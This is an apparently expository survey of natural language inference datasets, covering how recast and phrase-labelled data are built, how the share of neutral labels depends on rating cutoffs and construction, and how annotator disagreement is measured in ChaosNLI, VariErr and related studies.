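Poliak and colleagues tried to repair the relation data more directly. They showed crowd workers each hypothesis without its premise, asked how serious its grammatical errors were, and removed the 2,056 pairs with major errors, about 7% of the total. In the test set, where each pair had three to five ratings, they kept only pairs on which all the annotators agreed, then dropped 16 with a rating of 4 because some were arguably entailments. This cut the test set from 3,670 pairs to 761. Some errors remained in the VerbNet data, such as "Floss were used".

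Wrong labels can come from the source, and removing bad grammar does not correct them. One DPR premise is about injections used against cancer in patients "because they have a special type of drug". "They" must refer to the injections, but the hypothesis that the patients have the drug is marked as entailed. In SPR, White and colleagues' annotator objected to a not-entailed label for the hypothesis that a type of computer technology still existed after a machine stopped employing it. The technology would obviously still exist, but the template makes the question strange, which may have affected the rating.

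### Question-answering data

Question-answering datasets suit recasting because an answer is a claim that some text should support. One method is to combine the question and answer into a statement, as the PASCAL annotators did by hand and Keinan and Tsarfaty did with a language model. If a program did this for every option of a four-option multiple-choice question, only one statement in four (25%) would be entailed. A dataset built only from correct answers needs another source of not-entailed pairs. In SciTail, these pairs came from search results that did not support the answer.

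QNLI, one of the tasks in GLUE, uses questions from SQuAD without rewriting them. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which people marked the answers. A program pairs each question with each sentence of its paragraph and discards pairs with little word overlap. It labels a pair "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer. Since a question can't be true or false, this is entailment only in a loose sense.

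Pairing questions with sentences also makes the label proportions depend on paragraph length. If one sentence in a five-sentence paragraph contains the answer, 20% of the pairs are entailed before any filtering. Removing two of the other pairs raises this to 33%. As with SciTail, discarding pairs can change the proportions a lot without changing any labels.

### Labels from "however" and "therefore"

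Linking phrases in scientific writing already act as labels of a sort. An author who starts a sentence with "However" indicates that it contrasts with the one before. In *SciNLI* (2022) and *MSciNLI* (2024), Sadat and Caragea used such phrases to label more than 228,000 training pairs from computer science papers. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to psychology, engineering and public health.

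Their program looked for neighbouring sentences where the second starts with a linking phrase. It assigned the label that goes with the phrase, then deleted the phrase so that it couldn't reveal the label. For neutral pairs, it combined two non-adjacent sentences from the same paper. Three annotators then judged each pair from the two sentences alone.

| Label | How the program finds a pair | Pairs judged | Automatic label matched |
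|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | "However", "In contrast" and similar | 744 | Over 93% |
| Reasoning | "Therefore", "As a result" and similar | 744 | Over 93% |
| Entailment | "Specifically", "In other words" and similar | 744 | Over 93% |
| Neutral | Two sentences that are not neighbours | 1,021 | 68.3% |

The automatic label matched the human one for 2,791 of the 3,253 pairs, or about 86%. Neutral labels matched least often because the rule for assigning them relies on the distance between two sentences, which is weak evidence that they are unrelated. Most of the sentences came from abstracts, which are so short that even sentences far apart are often about the same point. The researchers needed an extra round of neutral pairs to make up for those that failed, and this lowered the overall rate, which would have been about 88% if all four labels had been equally common.

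The final dataset excludes the pairs that didn't match and keeps 225 pairs per label in each field. Each label therefore makes up exactly 25% of the 2,700 pairs, but this even split was a target and doesn't show how often each label occurs in scientific writing.

That check covers only the pairs used for testing. The training pairs in the two earlier datasets, SciNLI and MSciNLI, still have their automatic labels. Annotators agreed with the automatic labels on 85.8% of the checked pairs in SciNLI and 88.0% in MSciNLI. If the training pairs are similar, annotators would reject the labels on around 30,000 of them.

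Here "entailment" includes any sentence that specifies, generalises or restates the other, so high agreement with the linking phrases doesn't mean that these are entailments in the usual sense. In one published pair with this label, the first sentence reports that binge eating disorder in one or both parents was associated with their children's development. The second reports that a diagnosis in both parents directly affected infants' emotional problems. The second is more specific, so a reader could not infer it from the first, and SNLI's annotators would probably have called the pair neutral.

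This unusual definition may help explain the scores. Shaik and colleagues trained smaller models on the earlier datasets, and the best reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 78% averaged over the four labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, reached only about 63% with four examples in the prompt. A Llama 2 model, from 2023, scored 83% after training on SciNLI. Four examples may not be enough to teach a model what "entailment" means in this dataset, which it can learn by training on thousands of labelled pairs. Models that saw only the second sentence still scored about 55%, so some clues to the label remain after the linking phrase is deleted.

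Collecting pairs by their linking phrases also misses the many pairs whose connection the writer leaves unstated. Shaik and colleagues collected neighbouring sentences with no linking phrase and used a trained model to predict their labels. They kept a prediction only if the model gave it a probability of at least 60% and it fitted the sentences' positions, which ruled out "neutral" for neighbours. Training on these pairs before the usual ones raised the best smaller model's score from 78.2% to 79.7%.

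## What does neutral mean, and why does its share vary?

The neutral label covers hypotheses unrelated to the premise, plausible additions to it, and conclusions that are likely but uncertain. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked crowd workers how probable various SNLI hypotheses were, including five labelled neutral for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone". Their estimates for these included 95% for "A man performs a song", 84% for "A man is performing on stage", 14% for "A man performing in a bar", and 0.6% for "A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium".

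### Uncertain facts and uncertain readings

Readers can be completely sure that a pair is neutral even when the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the premise "A person flips a coin" and the hypothesis "That flip comes up heads".

Other pairs are uncertain because the text has two readings. One SNLI pair describes two people embracing, and its label depends on which way they face. People usually face opposite directions when they embrace, but they face the same way if one hugs the other from behind. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* calls this a "conflicting neutral", because there are strong reasons for both entailment and contradiction. In a "true neutral", like the coin, there are no strong reasons for either. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) similarly distinguishes a single uncertain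 inference from several readings that may each have a definite label, for instance when a word could refer to two different people or times.

SNLI gives the embrace pair no gold label, because its annotators reached no majority. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* would count it as neutral. Counting all 176 test pairs without a gold label as neutral would raise the neutral share from 32.8% to 34.0%, just enough to make neutral the most common label. However, votes are weak evidence of which kind of neutral a pair is, because a split vote can also come from careless annotators and none of the datasets recorded why people chose neutral.

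### One boat or two

The label often depends on coreference, which here means whether the two sentences describe the same event. For example, a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific and a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking.

A neutral pair can also become an entailment if we assume that both sentences describe the same event. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" means New York. The table compares the two assumptions. The first three pairs come from Bowman and colleagues, and the last is invented.

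| Premise | Hypothesis | If the events may differ | If the event must be the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean | Neutral | Contradiction |
| A tourist visited New York | A tourist visited the city | Neutral | Entailment |
| Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court | I had a sandwich for lunch today | Neutral | Contradiction |
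| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean | A boat sank in a storm | Neutral | Neutral |

If two sentences must describe the same event, a sentence about a court appointment contradicts one about a lunch, because no single event is both. Almost any two sentences drawn at random would contradict each other in this way. The neutral share of randomly drawn pairs could therefore be close to 0% under that rule, and close to 100% if the sentences may describe different events.

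SNLI's photographs are a compromise, because one scene can contain several events. If a premise describes a dog lying in the grass, people could be picnicking behind it, so a hypothesis about a picnic can be neutral. But readers may still disagree about who a sentence refers to. One SNLI premise describes bike riders in a parade "with onlookers nearby", and a worker wrote "People are sitting and watching a parade" as a contradiction, probably thinking of the riders. When Zhang and colleagues had the pair rated again, the new raters called the hypothesis plausible, presumably because the onlookers could be sitting.

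SICK's annotators had no guidance on this question, and the 611 doubtful pairs alone could change the dataset's neutral share by about six percentage points.

### JOCI: five ratings instead of three labels

Even when readers agree on the scene, someone has to decide how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed. The Johns Hopkins Ordinal Common-sense Inference dataset (JOCI) postpones this decision by collecting ratings from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the five levels with these pairs:

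| Rating | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 5, very likely | Sam bought a new clock | The clock runs |
| 4, likely | Dave found an axe in his garage | A car is parked in the garage |
| 3, plausible | Tom was accidentally shot by his teammate in the army | The teammate dies |
| 2, technically possible | Two friends were in a heated game of checkers | A person shoots the checkers |
| 1, impossible | Some friends decided to swim in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

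Programs wrote the hypotheses in the main part of the dataset, because Zhang and colleagues wanted inferences that people would accept but might not think of. Most came from a method based on general knowledge in news text:

1. A program extracted simple statements from a large news archive and removed the details, so that "a long, dark corridor" became "corridor" and a named person became "person".
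2. It turned these statements into templates and linked them to word meanings. For example, it linked "person borrow ___ from library" to "book".
3. It chose templates for each meaning in three ways. It took the most frequent ones, it took those that best distinguished the meaning from related ones, and it used a dictionary's category relations to produce statements such as that a book is a publication.
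4. It picked a noun from a premise and put it into one of the templates for that noun.

The other method used a neural network trained on SNLI's entailed pairs to write a hypothesis from either the whole premise or a single word. Given only "dustpan", the network wrote "a person is cleaning".

How the templates were chosen affected the ratings. Hypotheses stating that one thing is a kind of another were mostly rated either impossible or very likely, since such statements tend to be either true or false. The other two ways of choosing templates produced many more ratings in between, so the neutral share depends partly on how many hypotheses each method contributed.

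Three workers rated each pair, and the median became its rating. The workers judged whether the hypothesis was true "during or shortly after" the situation in the premise. Zhang and colleagues note that without that limit, most sentences would be technically possible in some imaginary world. A longer period would presumably have moved some pairs out of "impossible".

The workers judged 50,832 pairs at about two cents each. After removing hypotheses that made no sense, Zhang and colleagues had 39,093 pairs, of which 33,117 had machine-written hypotheses. They show the ratings in a bar chart without counts, and report that each of the five levels has many examples.

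### How the cutoffs change the neutral share

Poliak and colleagues labeled pairs rated 1 as contradiction, 2 to 4 as neutral, and 5 as entailment. They applied this rule only to the pairs with machine-written hypotheses. The most common label, presumably neutral because it combines three of the five ratings, covers 57% to 58% of their development and test pairs. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) reused the rule.

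Converting ratings to labels can make very different pairs neutral. In one neutral pair from *pietrolesci/joci*, a converted copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a boy is holding the railing of a bridge and the hypothesis is "Police defuse the bridge", which raters gave a 2. In another, two children reach down to retrieve a ball and the hypothesis is "The ball rolled away", which raters gave a 4.

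The published counts for one part of JOCI cover every rating, so readers can calculate the effect of other cutoffs there. That part comes from COPA, a test in which a program reads about an event and chooses the more likely of two possible effects. Zhang and colleagues asked raters to judge both effects for 500 events, which makes 1,000 pairs. The raters called 12 pairs impossible, 190 technically possible, 327 plausible, 300 likely and 171 very likely.

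| Ratings counted as contradiction / neutral / entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2–4 / 5 (Poliak and colleagues' rule) | 1.2% | 81.7% | 17.1% |
| 1–2 / 3–4 / 5 | 20.2% | 62.7% | 17.1% |
| 1 / 2–3 / 4–5 | 1.2% | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| 1–2 / 3 / 4–5 | 20.2% | 32.7% | 47.1% |

The neutral share ranges from 33% to 82% even though the ratings stay the same. The range is unusually wide because COPA's designers chose effects that were neither certain nor absurd, but the share would also vary, though less, in any dataset with many middle ratings.

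The conversion also discards the difference in plausibility between an event's two effects, which COPA depends on. Poliak and colleagues' rule labels both effects neutral for 329 of the 500 events, even though raters gave the correct effect the higher rating for 254 of those.

### What re-rating SNLI showed

Zhang and colleagues had people re-rate 2,976 SNLI pairs, with nearly equal numbers of each label. Raters mostly called the entailments very likely and the neutral hypotheses plausible. They tended to call the contradictions impossible or technically possible.

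This broadly supports the order of SNLI's labels, but it suggests a different lower cutoff for JOCI. If SNLI's contradictions are often technically possible, a JOCI pair rated 2 is sometimes closer to an SNLI contradiction than to an SNLI neutral pair. Poliak and colleagues count every pair rated 2 as neutral. The upper cutoff is also debatable. In the Add-one data, which use a similar five-point scale, an average rating of 3.5 is enough for entailment in the training and development sets.

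The published error scores give a rough idea of how much the rule would change SNLI. One of Zhang and colleagues' baselines gave every pair the average rating, rounded to a whole number, which their other scores imply was 3. Guessing 3 is off by two for a rating of 1 or 5, and by one for a rating of 2 or 4. Squaring these errors gives

mean squared error = 4 × (share rated 1 or 5) + (share rated 2 or 4).

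Only a third of the sampled SNLI training pairs were neutral in SNLI, but 38% to 51% would be neutral under Poliak and colleagues' rule, which counts ratings of 2, 3 and 4 as neutral. This range follows from the mean squared error of guessing 3 for every pair, which was 2.46. A pair rated 1 or 5 has a squared error of 4, a pair rated 2 or 4 has a squared error of 1, and a pair rated 3 has none, so between 49% and 62% of the pairs must have been rated 1 or 5.

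### Probabilities instead of labels

Chen and colleagues replaced the five ratings with a 10,000-step slider from 0% to 100%. The slider gave finer control near the two ends, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%. Two or three workers rated each of 61,597 SNLI pairs, and the researchers averaged their answers.

In the training data, workers' average rating was 93% for entailments, 43% for neutral pairs and 2% for contradictions, but the ratings of individual pairs overlap a great deal across labels. Workers gave only 78% to an entailment in which a boy hits a ball with a bat and the hypothesis is that a child is playing in a baseball game, but 95% to the neutral hypothesis that the man at the microphone performs a song. They gave 50% to a contradiction in which a wrestler in blue celebrates and the hypothesis is that he is undefeated. So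 no pair of cutoffs on this scale would reproduce SNLI's labels.

*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* criticises the scale. Plotted without stretching the ends of the scale, the scores for neutral pairs run from 0 to 1, with one cluster near the middle and another near 0. The low end of the slider was marked "impossible", but some workers may have used it for anything that did not follow from the premise. The dataset also gives only the average of two workers' scores, so 0.5 could mean that both chose the middle or that they chose opposite ends.

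The paper also objects that the scores fit poorly with SNLI's original votes, but some of its examples are less convincing. Four of five SNLI annotators chose neutral and one chose contradiction for both of these pairs:

- A singer performs on stage with dramatic lighting, and the hypothesis is that a singer is on American Idol. The score is 0.01.
- A small boy plays in a paddling pool, and the hypothesis is that a boy is cooling off during the summer. The score is 0.89.

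Both scores are sensible, because few singers on a stage are on American Idol and most boys in paddling pools are there in summer. SNLI's annotators judged whether the premise shows the hypothesis to be true or false, while Chen and colleagues' workers judged how likely the hypothesis was, so the two sets of answers need not match. A third example looks like a mistake, because the hypothesis that a man is sitting on a ledge scores 0.88 although the premise describes a woman sitting there.

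Fixed cutoffs also don't account for differences in how people use a scale. One person may use 80% to mean "certainly" and another to mean "probably". *NOPE* (2021), a dataset about presuppositions, estimates separate cutoffs for each participant. Participants rated some MultiNLI pairs that already had labels. For each participant, the researchers chose the cutoffs that best reproduced those labels, giving that person's ratings 50 times the weight of other people's. They then used these cutoffs to convert the person's remaining ratings into the three labels.

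Another approach ranks hypotheses by plausibility, which avoids having to choose cutoffs. Li, Chen and Van Durme (2019), in *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility*, treated entailment as more plausible than neutral, and neutral as more plausible than contradiction. For the premise "I just stopped where I was", the neutral hypothesis "I stopped running right where I was" should rank below "I stopped in my tracks" and above "I continued on my way". They trained a model to score the more plausible hypothesis higher by a set margin, instead of pushing its probability towards 1 and the other's towards 0. This raised the 2019 model's accuracy on COPA from 73.4% to 75.4%.

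### Making undecided pairs to order

Dataset makers who want more neutral pairs often have to create them separately. A template can guarantee that a hypothesis is true or false, for example by adding "not", but guaranteeing that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true is harder. *LoNLI* (2021), which generates pairs from 363 templates, has relatively few neutral pairs for this reason.

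Pairing sentences at random is an easier way to get neutral pairs. *InferES* (2022), a Spanish dataset, had too few and used four automatic rules to make more. One rule matched each premise with random passages on the same topic. The researchers checked 240 of the new pairs and found that 237 were neutral. The two texts had something in common, such as a topic or a name, in 55% of the pairs, and the connection was strong in 26%. But annotators found no connection in nearly half the pairs, and a program can label those neutral just by detecting a change of subject.

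In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) measured the damage that easy examples can do in fact verification. In this task, a program reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. The evidence works like a premise and the claim like a hypothesis, so "not enough information" corresponds closely to neutral.

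Using scientific claims from a dataset called SciFact, the researchers made "not enough information" examples in five ways. Each method other than the last two leaves an obvious shortcut:

- **Placeholder:** a fixed marker says that there is no evidence, so a model only has to recognise the marker.
- **Unrelated passage:** a model only has to notice that the topics differ.
- **Predictable position:** the sentence doesn't settle the claim, but it always comes from a similar place in its source, which a model can learn to recognise.
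- **Search near-miss:** a search engine finds a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it.
- **Cited document:** the sentence comes from a document cited for the claim, but it is not one of the sentences that settle it.

Every test set had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 claims with insufficient evidence (34.5%). The sets differed only in how the insufficient-evidence examples were made.

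A model trained on placeholders got a perfect F1 score for "not enough information" when the test also used placeholders, but it scored zero when the test used the near-misses or the cited documents. The same thing happened with three different models, each trained five times.

The researchers also tested the models on 54 difficult examples that two people had confirmed were undecided. The table shows how many of these one model, DeBERTa, recognised after different kinds of training.

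| "Not enough information" examples used in training | Difficult examples recognised |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% |
| Predictable positions | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% |
| Cited documents | 67.9% |
| Search near-misses | 69.1% |
| Mixture of the three easy kinds | 17.8% |
| Mixture of the two hard kinds | 77.0% |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5% |

Most of the models' mistakes were the dangerous kind, in which they labelled undecided claims as supported. The model trained on unrelated passages did this for 57% of the undecided claims, and the one trained on predictable positions did it for 91%. Both had apparently learned to treat evidence on the same topic as a claim as proof of that claim.

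Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. Without extra training, it recognised 96.3% of the difficult examples, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often (45.3% of the time, when the true share was 34.5%). Training on poor examples can remove this ability, since the model recognised only 1.1% after training on placeholders. After training on all five kinds, it recognised 85.6% and chose the label about as often as it should.

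People checked 250 of the hard examples, which were near-misses and cited-document examples, and found that 10.8% were invalid, for instance because the evidence did settle the claim. The easy methods rarely produce invalid examples, which makes them tempting. With only 54 difficult examples, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 0% and 69% is far too large to be chance. The full experiment covered only scientific claims, though the collapse after placeholder training also appeared on two sets of claims about Wikipedia articles.

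### Is there a natural share of neutral?

A share measured on random pairs looks like the obvious candidate, but it depends on the size of the collection. Suppose that readers allow the events to differ, and that each sentence entails or contradicts about *k* of the other sentences in a collection of *n*. A randomly drawn pair is then neutral with probability

1 − *k* / (*n* − 1).

In a hypothetical collection of 100 news stories, each ten sentences long, every sentence entails or contradicts two others in its own story and none elsewhere. Within a story, each sentence can be paired with 9 others, 7 of which are neutral to it, so 78% of pairs are neutral. Across the whole collection, each sentence can be paired with 999 others, 997 of which are neutral to it, so 99.8% of pairs are neutral. Adding more such stories would push the second figure closer to 100% without any change in the language.

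*Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI* (2024) found that 93% of its sentence pairs from news media were neutral. The researchers also labelled whether one sentence factually supported or undermined the other, and by that standard only 70% were neutral. In the 23% that made up the difference, one sentence supported or undermined the other without settling whether it was true.

These weaker relations are much less common in pairs written to fit a given label. In the news data, 84% of the supporting pairs were not entailments and 63% of the undermining pairs were not contradictions. In a MultiNLI sample, where workers had written hypotheses to be definitely correct or incorrect, the figures were 32% and 2%. News sentences often make each other more or less believable, and most of those pairs have to be labeled neutral in a three-label dataset.

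## How much do annotators disagree, and does the protocol matter?

The share of neutral labels in a dataset depends partly on pairs that annotators disagree about. In an invented example, the premise is "A chef slices a large onion" and the hypothesis is "The chef is preparing dinner". Suppose five annotators label the pair neutral by three votes to two. If 100 people then label it, and 55 choose entailment and 45 choose neutral, the majority label changes from neutral to entailment.

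If 55 of 100 annotators choose entailment and 45 choose neutral, the gold label is entailment, and a program that answers "neutral" is marked wrong even though nearly half the annotators agree with it. If six of the 55 had chosen neutral instead, the label would have been neutral. Smaller panels are less reliable. If 55% of all readers favour entailment and the rest favour neutral, five randomly chosen readers will produce a neutral majority 41% of the time. A panel of 100 will do so about 13% of the time and tie in another 5% of cases.

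Pairs like this can shift the label proportions of a whole dataset. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, each pair has 100 votes, a third of the pairs fall under each label, and 600 of the entailments have a 55–45 split like the chef's. If six voters on each of those 600 pairs switch from entailment to neutral, only 3,600 of the million votes change, but the entailment share falls from 33.3% to 27.3% and the neutral share rises to 39.3%. In practice, some close pairs would move the other way and cancel part of the shift.

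### Testing for a second cluster of opinion

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether split votes are noise around a single correct answer or arise because groups of people read the same sentence pair differently. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets made under different protocols: SNLI and MultiNLI (elicited), JOCI (judged by crowd workers), the second PASCAL challenge (judged by experts) and the Diverse NLI Collection (recast).

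Fifty people rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", with the same short instructions for every dataset. After removing unreliable workers and answers of "does not make sense", Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings so that avoiding the ends of the slider would not count as disagreement.

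For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which is what random noise around one true value should produce. The second could combine several bell curves:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *wₖ* N(*x*; *μₖ*, *σₖ*²),

where *μₖ* is the centre of cluster *k*, *σₖ* is its spread and *wₖ* is the share of ratings that belong to it. Extra curves can always be bent to fit the ratings used for fitting, but they predict the ten unseen ratings better only if the clusters are real. In this test the more flexible model almost never did worse than the single curve, and sometimes did better.

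About 20% of the pairs had a second cluster with a weight above 0.2, and very few had a third. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth. Most pairs had a single cluster, so one answer is a fair summary for them.

### ChaosNLI: 100 labels for each disputed pair

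Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the three usual labels and collected 100 annotations for each pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's. They chose pairs whose gold label had received only three of five votes.

With 100 labels per pair, the researchers could not use agreement to spot careless workers, so they tested the workers on easy pairs. To find these, they had collected 50 labels for each pair in a separate set and kept the pairs on which more than 95% of people agreed. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy pairs. Others later lost access for mislabeling too many of the easy pairs mixed in with the real ones.

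The new majority differed from the old one for 25.0% of the disputed SNLI pairs and 31.8% of the disputed MultiNLI pairs. Assuming no other labels would change, this is 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

Two SNLI pairs had the same original vote, three for entailment and two for neutral, but very different results in a new vote. In the first, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". The new vote was 50–50. In the second, a woman on a bench wears headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. In the new vote, 93 people chose neutral and seven chose entailment. If 7% of readers favour entailment, five random readers will give it a majority about three times in a thousand. But a development set has about 10,000 pairs, so a few such accidents are likely, and selecting pairs with 3–2 votes picks them out.

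The changes also moved the label proportions, and in different directions for the two datasets.

| Disputed pairs from | Measure | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Old gold labels | 32.1% | 44.7% | 23.2% |
| SNLI | New majority labels | 27.8% | 53.7% | 18.5% |
| SNLI | All new votes | 29.8% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| MultiNLI | Old gold labels | 32.1% | 45.1% | 22.8% |
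| MultiNLI | New majority labels | 46.3% | 36.5% | 17.2% |
| MultiNLI | All new votes | 40.3% | 39.3% | 20.5% |

Across the full development sets, this would add about 1.4 percentage points to SNLI's neutral share and 2.3 points to MultiNLI's entailment share. Nie and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI's mixture of genres explains the difference. The new wording of the neutral option ("neither" definitely correct nor definitely incorrect) can't easily explain it, because both datasets originally used wording closer to "might be true".

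A second panel of 100 different people then labelled 200 of the pairs from each dataset. Its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but matched the original gold label on only 77.5% and 66%. The two panels also split in similar proportions on each pair, so the disagreement is largely reproducible.

Pairs that look settled can also divide a larger panel. A common measure of disagreement is entropy,

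*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of annotators who chose label *i*. It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.99 for a 55–45 split and 1.58 when the three labels are equally popular. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original labels had agreed, 50 new labels per pair gave an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed SNLI pairs.

### Separating mistakes from different readings

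A reproducible split among annotators could still include mistakes, since many people can make the same one. This probably happened in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), which used sentences such as "She started the book", where the reader has to supply an activity like reading or writing. Workers disagreed because some failed to imagine an alternative scenario. Usually only one label was correct, so keeping all their votes would have kept the errors too.

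*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) had annotators explain each label as they gave it. They often gave sound reasons for labels that differed from the original one, and some chose the same label for different reasons. An earlier version, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), included 12 pairs whose MultiNLI labels had been unanimous. The original label was still the most popular for all 12, but some annotators again defended other labels. Most individuals gave a clear judgment, so the variation came mainly from differences between people rather than individual uncertainty.

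*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second step. Four annotators gave one or more labels to each of 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, shown without names and including their own, made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it to that pair rejected their own explanation.

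In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction and two chose neutral. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations. This left only neutral, on the grounds that the maximum price can't be inferred from the minimum.

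| Labels kept | Different labels, summed over the 500 pairs | Average per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own authors still accepted them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale as kappa. The annotators later judged 129 of their own 878 labels (15%) to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 pairs. That is more than the number of labels removed, so it probably includes pairs where an annotator rejected one explanation but another explanation still supported the label.

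Much of the variation remained after the checks, but how much depends on whose judgments count. In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction that its own author had rejected. The reverse was common for neutral labels. Of the 153 neutral explanations that someone's check removed, only the other annotators rejected 92. Agreement rose partly because deleting labels that people reject tends to delete the minority ones. All 500 pairs came from ChaosNLI, so the error rate is weak evidence about MultiNLI as a whole.

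A later analysis of the same judgments suggests that annotators apply different standards. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) modelled the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for the most variance (1.16), but differences between the pairs accounted for almost as much (0.94). Particular combinations of writer and judge added 0.23. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than one shared truth. But with only four judges, one unusually strict or lenient person could produce much of this result.

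Other researchers have looked for causes of disagreement in the sentences. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to search ChaosNLI's hypotheses for words that change which inferences are valid and so might confuse people, such as "not", "every", "most" and "only". These words explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between pairs. Among the pairs that are also in VariErr, self-admitted errors were not detectably more common where such words appeared. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts annotators' explanations by type of reasoning, so researchers can see whether people who choose different labels also reason differently.

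Checking explanations by hand is slow. Each VariErr annotator spent about 41 hours on 500 pairs. GPT-4 was the best automatic method Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried in 2024 for finding errors, but it did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models both to write the explanations and to check them.

### How many annotators are enough?

The answer depends on what the labels are for. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained DeBERTa, a modest-sized language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs, using as labels the shares of votes from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators. Kohli then scored the model on other pairs by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the human vote shares, and by whether it was most uncertain about the pairs that people disagreed on most.

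The table shows the share of the possible improvement achieved with each number of annotators, where training on majority labels alone is 0% and training on all 100 votes is 100%.

| Annotators per pair | Matching the vote shares | Finding the disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators are therefore enough to match the vote shares, but finding the disputed pairs takes 20 to 50. The score for matching vote shares depends mostly on the size of the majority, which a few votes estimate fairly well. The score for finding disputed pairs also depends on the minority labels, which a small panel often misses. The same problem appears in the raw votes, without any model. Entropy calculated from three annotators correlates at only 0.44 with entropy from all 100, rising to 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for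 20. The usual three to five labels are therefore a poor guide to which pairs are disputed.

Kohli also tried making every training label slightly uncertain, by the same amount, as a free substitute for extra annotators. This brought the model's predictions closer to the vote shares but hardly helped it find the disputed pairs, because changing every label equally doesn't show which pairs are disputed.

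These thresholds come from disputed pairs, and pairs with obvious answers should need fewer votes. They also describe averages over many pairs. For a single pair with a true 55–45 split, the estimated entailment share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten votes and 5 points with 100. The earlier *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) reached a similar range. It had up to 1,000 labels per pair and found that 15 to 20 gave a close estimate of the full distribution.

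More labels per pair usually mean fewer pairs for the same money. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) found that, on a fixed budget, models predicted human disagreement better when trained on a small number of pairs with several labels each than on many pairs with one label each. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) similarly found that a statistical model of label uncertainty worked reasonably well with few pairs and many labels each, but failed with many pairs and few labels each. A dataset maker who only wants a majority label for training may still prefer more pairs.

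### Does the protocol change how much people disagree?

The protocol probably affects how much annotators disagree. Annotators who write a sentence to fit a label can choose a clear case, but those who judge existing pairs may be given one that a program assembled without a label in mind, which could fall between two labels. Judged datasets should therefore contain more disagreement, unless their makers discard the disputed pairs.

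Published agreement figures can't show whether the protocol matters, because the projects used different scales, workers and rules for discarding pairs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment is more useful because they gave pairs from all five datasets to the same pool of workers with the same instructions. They report that variation was highest in JOCI, which has machine-written hypotheses, and lowest in the PASCAL data, but comparable across all five. They don't give separate figures for each dataset.

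They do report how often the new majority, after conversion to labels, matched the published label:

| Dataset | Protocol | New majority matched the published label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 79.0% |
| Diverse NLI Collection | Recast, two labels | 78.0% |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 70.7% |
| Second PASCAL challenge | Judged by experts | 69.0% |
| JOCI | Judged by crowd workers | 65.1% |

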